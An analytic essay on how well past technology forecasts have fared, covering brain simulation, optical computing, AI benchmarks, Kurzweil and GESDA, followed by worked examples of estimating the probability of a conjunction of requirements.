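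The Human Brain Project ran for ten years and cost about €600 million, roughly two thirds of it from the EU. In 2014 hundreds of neuroscientists signed an open letter that criticised its narrow aims and its management, and Markram lost control of it the following year. The new leaders shifted its focus to shared research tools. By the time it ended in 2023, researchers had produced detailed brain atlases, neuromorphic computers and a set of online services called EBRAINS, but they had not simulated a human brain.

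The forecast missed by a wide margin. In 2015 Markram's group published a simulation of about 31,000 neurons from a rat's cortex. A human brain has nearly three million times as many. Even a simulation with the right number of neurons would have lacked a map of the human brain's wiring, which still doesn't exist. Markram could reasonably expect more computing power by 2019, but he also needed data that no existing method could collect.

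The British company Optalysys made an equally precise promise about optical computing. In 2014 it expected to sell an optical machine that would perform 17.1 billion billion calculations a second by 2020. It never delivered one, and it has since turned to hardware for computing on encrypted data. In 2022, two years after Optalysys's target date, Frontier became the first machine to pass one billion billion calculations a second on the standard supercomputer test, about one seventeenth of Optalysys's target. Frontier uses conventional processors and GPUs.

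### Forecasts that were too cautious

By contrast, forecasters have often underestimated AI progress. In 2021 the forecasting company Hypermind asked its forecasters how well the best AI model would do on MATH, a set of competition math problems, by June 2022. The best score was then about 7 percent. They predicted about 13 percent, but the actual result was 50 percent.

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked when an AI would earn a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Superforecasters, who have excellent records in forecasting contests, gave a median answer of 2035, and subject experts gave a median of 2030. Models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI reached gold-medal scores in July 2025.

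AI researchers have also revised their forecasts sharply. AI Impacts asks them when unaided machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, assuming science continues without major disruption. In 2022, the combined forecast gave a 50 percent chance by 2060. In the 2023 survey, which had 2,778 respondents, that date was 2047. A 13-year shift in one year suggests that the new date isn't very reliable either.

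Older surveys contain correct predictions too. In 1964 RAND, an American research organisation, questioned 82 experts in various fields. RAND's *How Accurate Were Predictions for the Future?* (2020) counts artificial organs and automatic translation among the many predictions that came true.

Discounting every bold forecast would therefore have failed badly for AI. The record supports a narrower rule of being more sceptical of forecasts that depend on surgery, on understanding the brain or on a new manufacturing process than of those that depend on software and existing chips. Convergence forecasts usually depend on both kinds of progress, so the slower kind determines when they could come true.

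### The War College's estimate for 2035

*Estimation of Technology Convergence by 2035* (Delcour, Duncan and colleagues, 2020) is the most detailed forecast whose target date has not yet passed. It examines eight fields, identifies 31 likely innovations and combines them into six convergences. Five students at the US Army War College, four of them military officers and one a diplomat, spent 24 weeks on the project and described themselves as non-experts.

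One of the six is about brain interfaces. Delcour and colleagues consider it "highly likely" that mass-produced links between people and computers will "reduce or even eliminate" the use of screens and touch on mobile devices by 2035. This forecast would be correct whether that use fell slightly or stopped entirely.

The same looseness affects forecasts that have already come due. The team thought FDA approval of smart contact lenses highly likely by 2025. Its main example was a lens with a built-in display from Mojo Vision, which stopped developing the product in 2023. But the team's definition also covered lenses that deliver medication, and the FDA approved one of those in 2022. So the forecast was right or wrong depending on which lens you count. Two others are easier to score:

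- By 2025, the industry would shift market share from phones, watches and tablets to nano-scale devices. This clearly failed.
- The FDA would probably approve a non-invasive prosthetic controlled by a brain interface between 2023 and 2027. In 2021 it authorised a headset and powered hand brace for stroke rehabilitation, which comes close to that description and arrived early.

The forecasts about brain-inspired AI are more ambitious. Duncan, who wrote that chapter, expected neuromorphic chips to show human-like memory for events by 2027. He reasoned that the Human Brain Project had mapped two brain regions in about two years, so researchers could finish the hippocampus by 2022 and then map one lobe of the cortex every two years until 2030. But he treated an early, partial model of a region as a finished map. His timeline also conflicts with another chapter of the same study, which describes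 a neural map of the human brain as highly unlikely by 2035.

The team then analysed how the 31 innovations affected the eight fields. Robotics, AI and autonomous systems seemed to gain the most from the others, while neurotechnology helped other fields but gained little itself. Almost the opposite has happened since, with AI decoders producing the large gains in speech implants and brain research contributing little to recent AI. The analysts based the network of influences on their own judgements in 2020, so the calculation could only reproduce those judgements.

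### GESDA's horizons

The Geneva Science and Diplomacy Anticipator (GESDA), a Swiss foundation, asks scientists what they expect in 5, 10 and 25 years. The 2024 edition drew on 2,100 scientists from 87 countries, according to *The Dawn of Exogenous Cognition and the Global Governance Imperative* (Heilprin, 2025). That total covers all of GESDA's subjects, and far fewer will have worked on the brain.

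GESDA's *Cognitive Enhancement* forecasts implants with 10,000 electrodes in the human cortex within five years, or by about 2030 counting from 2025, then up to 50,000 in ten years and millions in 25. Neuralink's implant has roughly 1,000 electrodes, so the number would have to grow by about 77 percent a year from now to reach 10,000 by 2030. In the main academic studies, it has grown by about 15 percent a year. If GESDA is right, electrode counts will rise sharply, but the benefits to users may grow much less.

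The same scientists are much more cautious about what the implants will do. They expect no major breakthrough for 12 to 15 years in decoding how brain activity becomes thought, or in joining artificial systems to the brain. For brain-inspired chips, they forecast more efficient sensors and wearables within five years, which is far short of running leading AI models. Heilprin says people's eyes and fingers will probably remain the most effective connection to outside intelligence. Although GESDA is optimistic about hardware, its forecasts therefore count against a step change in human abilities by 2029.

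GESDA is more open to surprises in AI itself. Its *2026 Executive Summary and Highlights* describes progress as "unlikely to be a smooth continuation of current trajectories" and mentions the brain as a possible source of methods that learn from less data. It doesn't give a date or say whether progress would speed up or slow down.

### Kurzweil's dates

Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and futurist, has long predicted that AI will reach human level by 2029 and that people will merge with vastly more powerful machines by 2045, an event he calls the "singularity". He also expects people to connect their brains to computers in the cloud during the 2030s.

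The 2029 date has an unusually clear test because Kurzweil bet $20,000 on it in 2002 against the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor. Three judges will each hold two-hour text conversations with a computer and three people. The computer must convince at least two judges that it is human, and the judges must rank it at least as human as two of the people. This is a fair test of conversation, but Kurzweil could win with a language model running on ordinary GPUs, which would not be evidence for or against convergence.

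Assessments of Kurzweil's predictions vary with who scores them. In *How My Predictions Are Faring*, Kurzweil judged 86 percent of his 147 predictions for 2009 to be correct or essentially correct. Volunteers later recruited by the AI researcher Stuart Armstrong scored the predictions for 2019 and found more than half clearly wrong. Kurzweil is unusual in having a forecasting record to check. Luu points out in *futurist predictions* that only a tiny fraction of the people who now make forecasts 10 to 50 years ahead have one.

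Kurzweil's best evidence is the price of computing, which he says has fallen at a steady exponential rate since the 1890 US census. Integrated circuits, which Moore's law describes, were the fifth technology to continue the trend, after electromechanical machines, relays, vacuum tubes and separate transistors. This history fits the weak form of the convergence claim better than the prediction of sudden change it is often used to support, because each new kind of hardware continued the trend when the previous one reached its limits. By Kurzweil's account, optical or analog chips could be essential to progress after 2030 without making it faster.

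### What AI timeline models leave out

The best-known AI forecasts hardly mention new processors or neurotechnology. The AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, has a model of when AI will automate AI research. The model's main inputs are computing power, research labour and the length of the tasks that AI systems can complete. It includes the amount of computing power but not the kind of chip that supplies it.

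The forecasting site Metaculus has a much-watched question on the first "weakly general" AI. A single system must:

- pass a Turing test of the kind used for the Loebner Silver Prize, an old chatbot contest
- score at least 90 percent on the Winograd challenge, which tests what pronouns refer to
- reach the 75th percentile on the mathematics section of the SAT, an American school exam, from images of the pages
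- explore all 24 rooms of the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* after less than 100 hours of play

A second question, on the first "general" AI, uses harder tests instead, including assembling a complicated model car. Neither question mentions hardware or asks forecasters for their reasons, so readers can't tell from the published date whether any forecasters expect a brain-inspired breakthrough.

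An older model did include both technologies. In 2020 the researcher Ajeya Cotra estimated how much computing it would take to train an AI with abilities comparable to a person's, using the brain's computation as a yardstick. She assumed that the price of computing would halve about every two and a half years. Her median date for transformative AI was around 2050, and in 2022 she moved it to 2040. The model used neuroscience for that yardstick but did not treat new brain research as a driver of progress.

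So omission from these models means something different for each technology. The models already include better chips that merely continue the trend in computing power. They leave out any sudden contribution from novel hardware, which is some evidence that experienced modellers don't expect one, since they had every reason to include a factor that would change their dates. A new learning method taken from the brain would count as an improvement in algorithms. The models forecast what AI can do, so they would leave out brain implants even if millions of people were about to get one, and that omission is no evidence about human enhancement.

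A modeller who ignores a promising chip with a small market share makes only a small error. If computing capacity keeps doubling every seven months and algorithms keep tripling in efficiency every year, their combined effect grows almost tenfold a year. New chips that suddenly multiplied the world's AI computing capacity by five would then bring progress forward by about eight months. Bringing it forward by two years would take a nearly 100-fold increase across the whole supply, on top of normal growth.

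### How to forecast a conjunction

A convergence forecast is usually a conjunction, meaning that several things must all happen. Imagine that a new type of chip will transform AI by the end of 2029 only if:

1. engineers enlarge a prototype until it can run a leading model;
2. developers adapt the models without losing accuracy;
3. the whole machine beats the GPUs of the day by a wide margin;
4. factories produce it in quantity.

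If, for illustration, each of the four parts has a 40 percent chance and they are independent, the chance of all four is 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4, or 2.6 percent. The whole can therefore be very unlikely even when each part looks quite possible. This is a problem for the War College team, whose convergence on brain interfaces draws on innovations in six fields. If "highly likely" means 80 percent and the six fields are independent, each would need a 96 percent chance of producing its innovations.

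But the parts probably aren't independent, because one cause could help all of them. Suppose there's a 25 percent chance that AI soon becomes extremely good at engineering research. If it does, each part has an 85 percent chance, and if it doesn't, each has 25 percent. The average for each part is still 40 percent, but the chance of all four is now

0.25 × 0.85⁴ + 0.75 × 0.25⁴ = 0.13

That is five times the earlier figure, because each success makes the others more likely. Once three parts have succeeded, AI has probably become good at engineering, and the chance of the fourth is 81 percent.

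Sceptics who multiply long lists of requirements often forget this. They can also make almost any outcome look impossible by dividing it into enough steps. Multiplying eight steps at 70 percent each gives less than 6 percent, even if the last four are nearly certain once the first four have happened. The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky calls this the multiple-stage fallacy. Forecasters can avoid it by estimating the probability of each step on the assumption that all the earlier ones have succeeded.

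There may also be several ways to achieve the same result. The next table gives the chance that at least one of five hypothetical designs succeeds if each has the same four requirements.

| | One design | Five designs |
|---|---|---|
| Everything independent | 2.6% | 12% |
| AI's engineering ability affects every part of every design | 13% | 26% |

The five designs depend on the same cause, so they tend to succeed or fail together. The chance that at least one succeeds is therefore lower than the 51 percent that five independent 13 percent chances would give. The shared cause helps the parts of any one design arrive at the same time, but it also makes the other designs less useful as backups if one fails.

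With five designs, the total is 26 percent, almost the same as the 25 percent chance that AI becomes extremely good at engineering. Adding more designs would barely change the total. A forecaster with these numbers should spend less time comparing chips and more time assessing whether AI can speed up engineering that soon.
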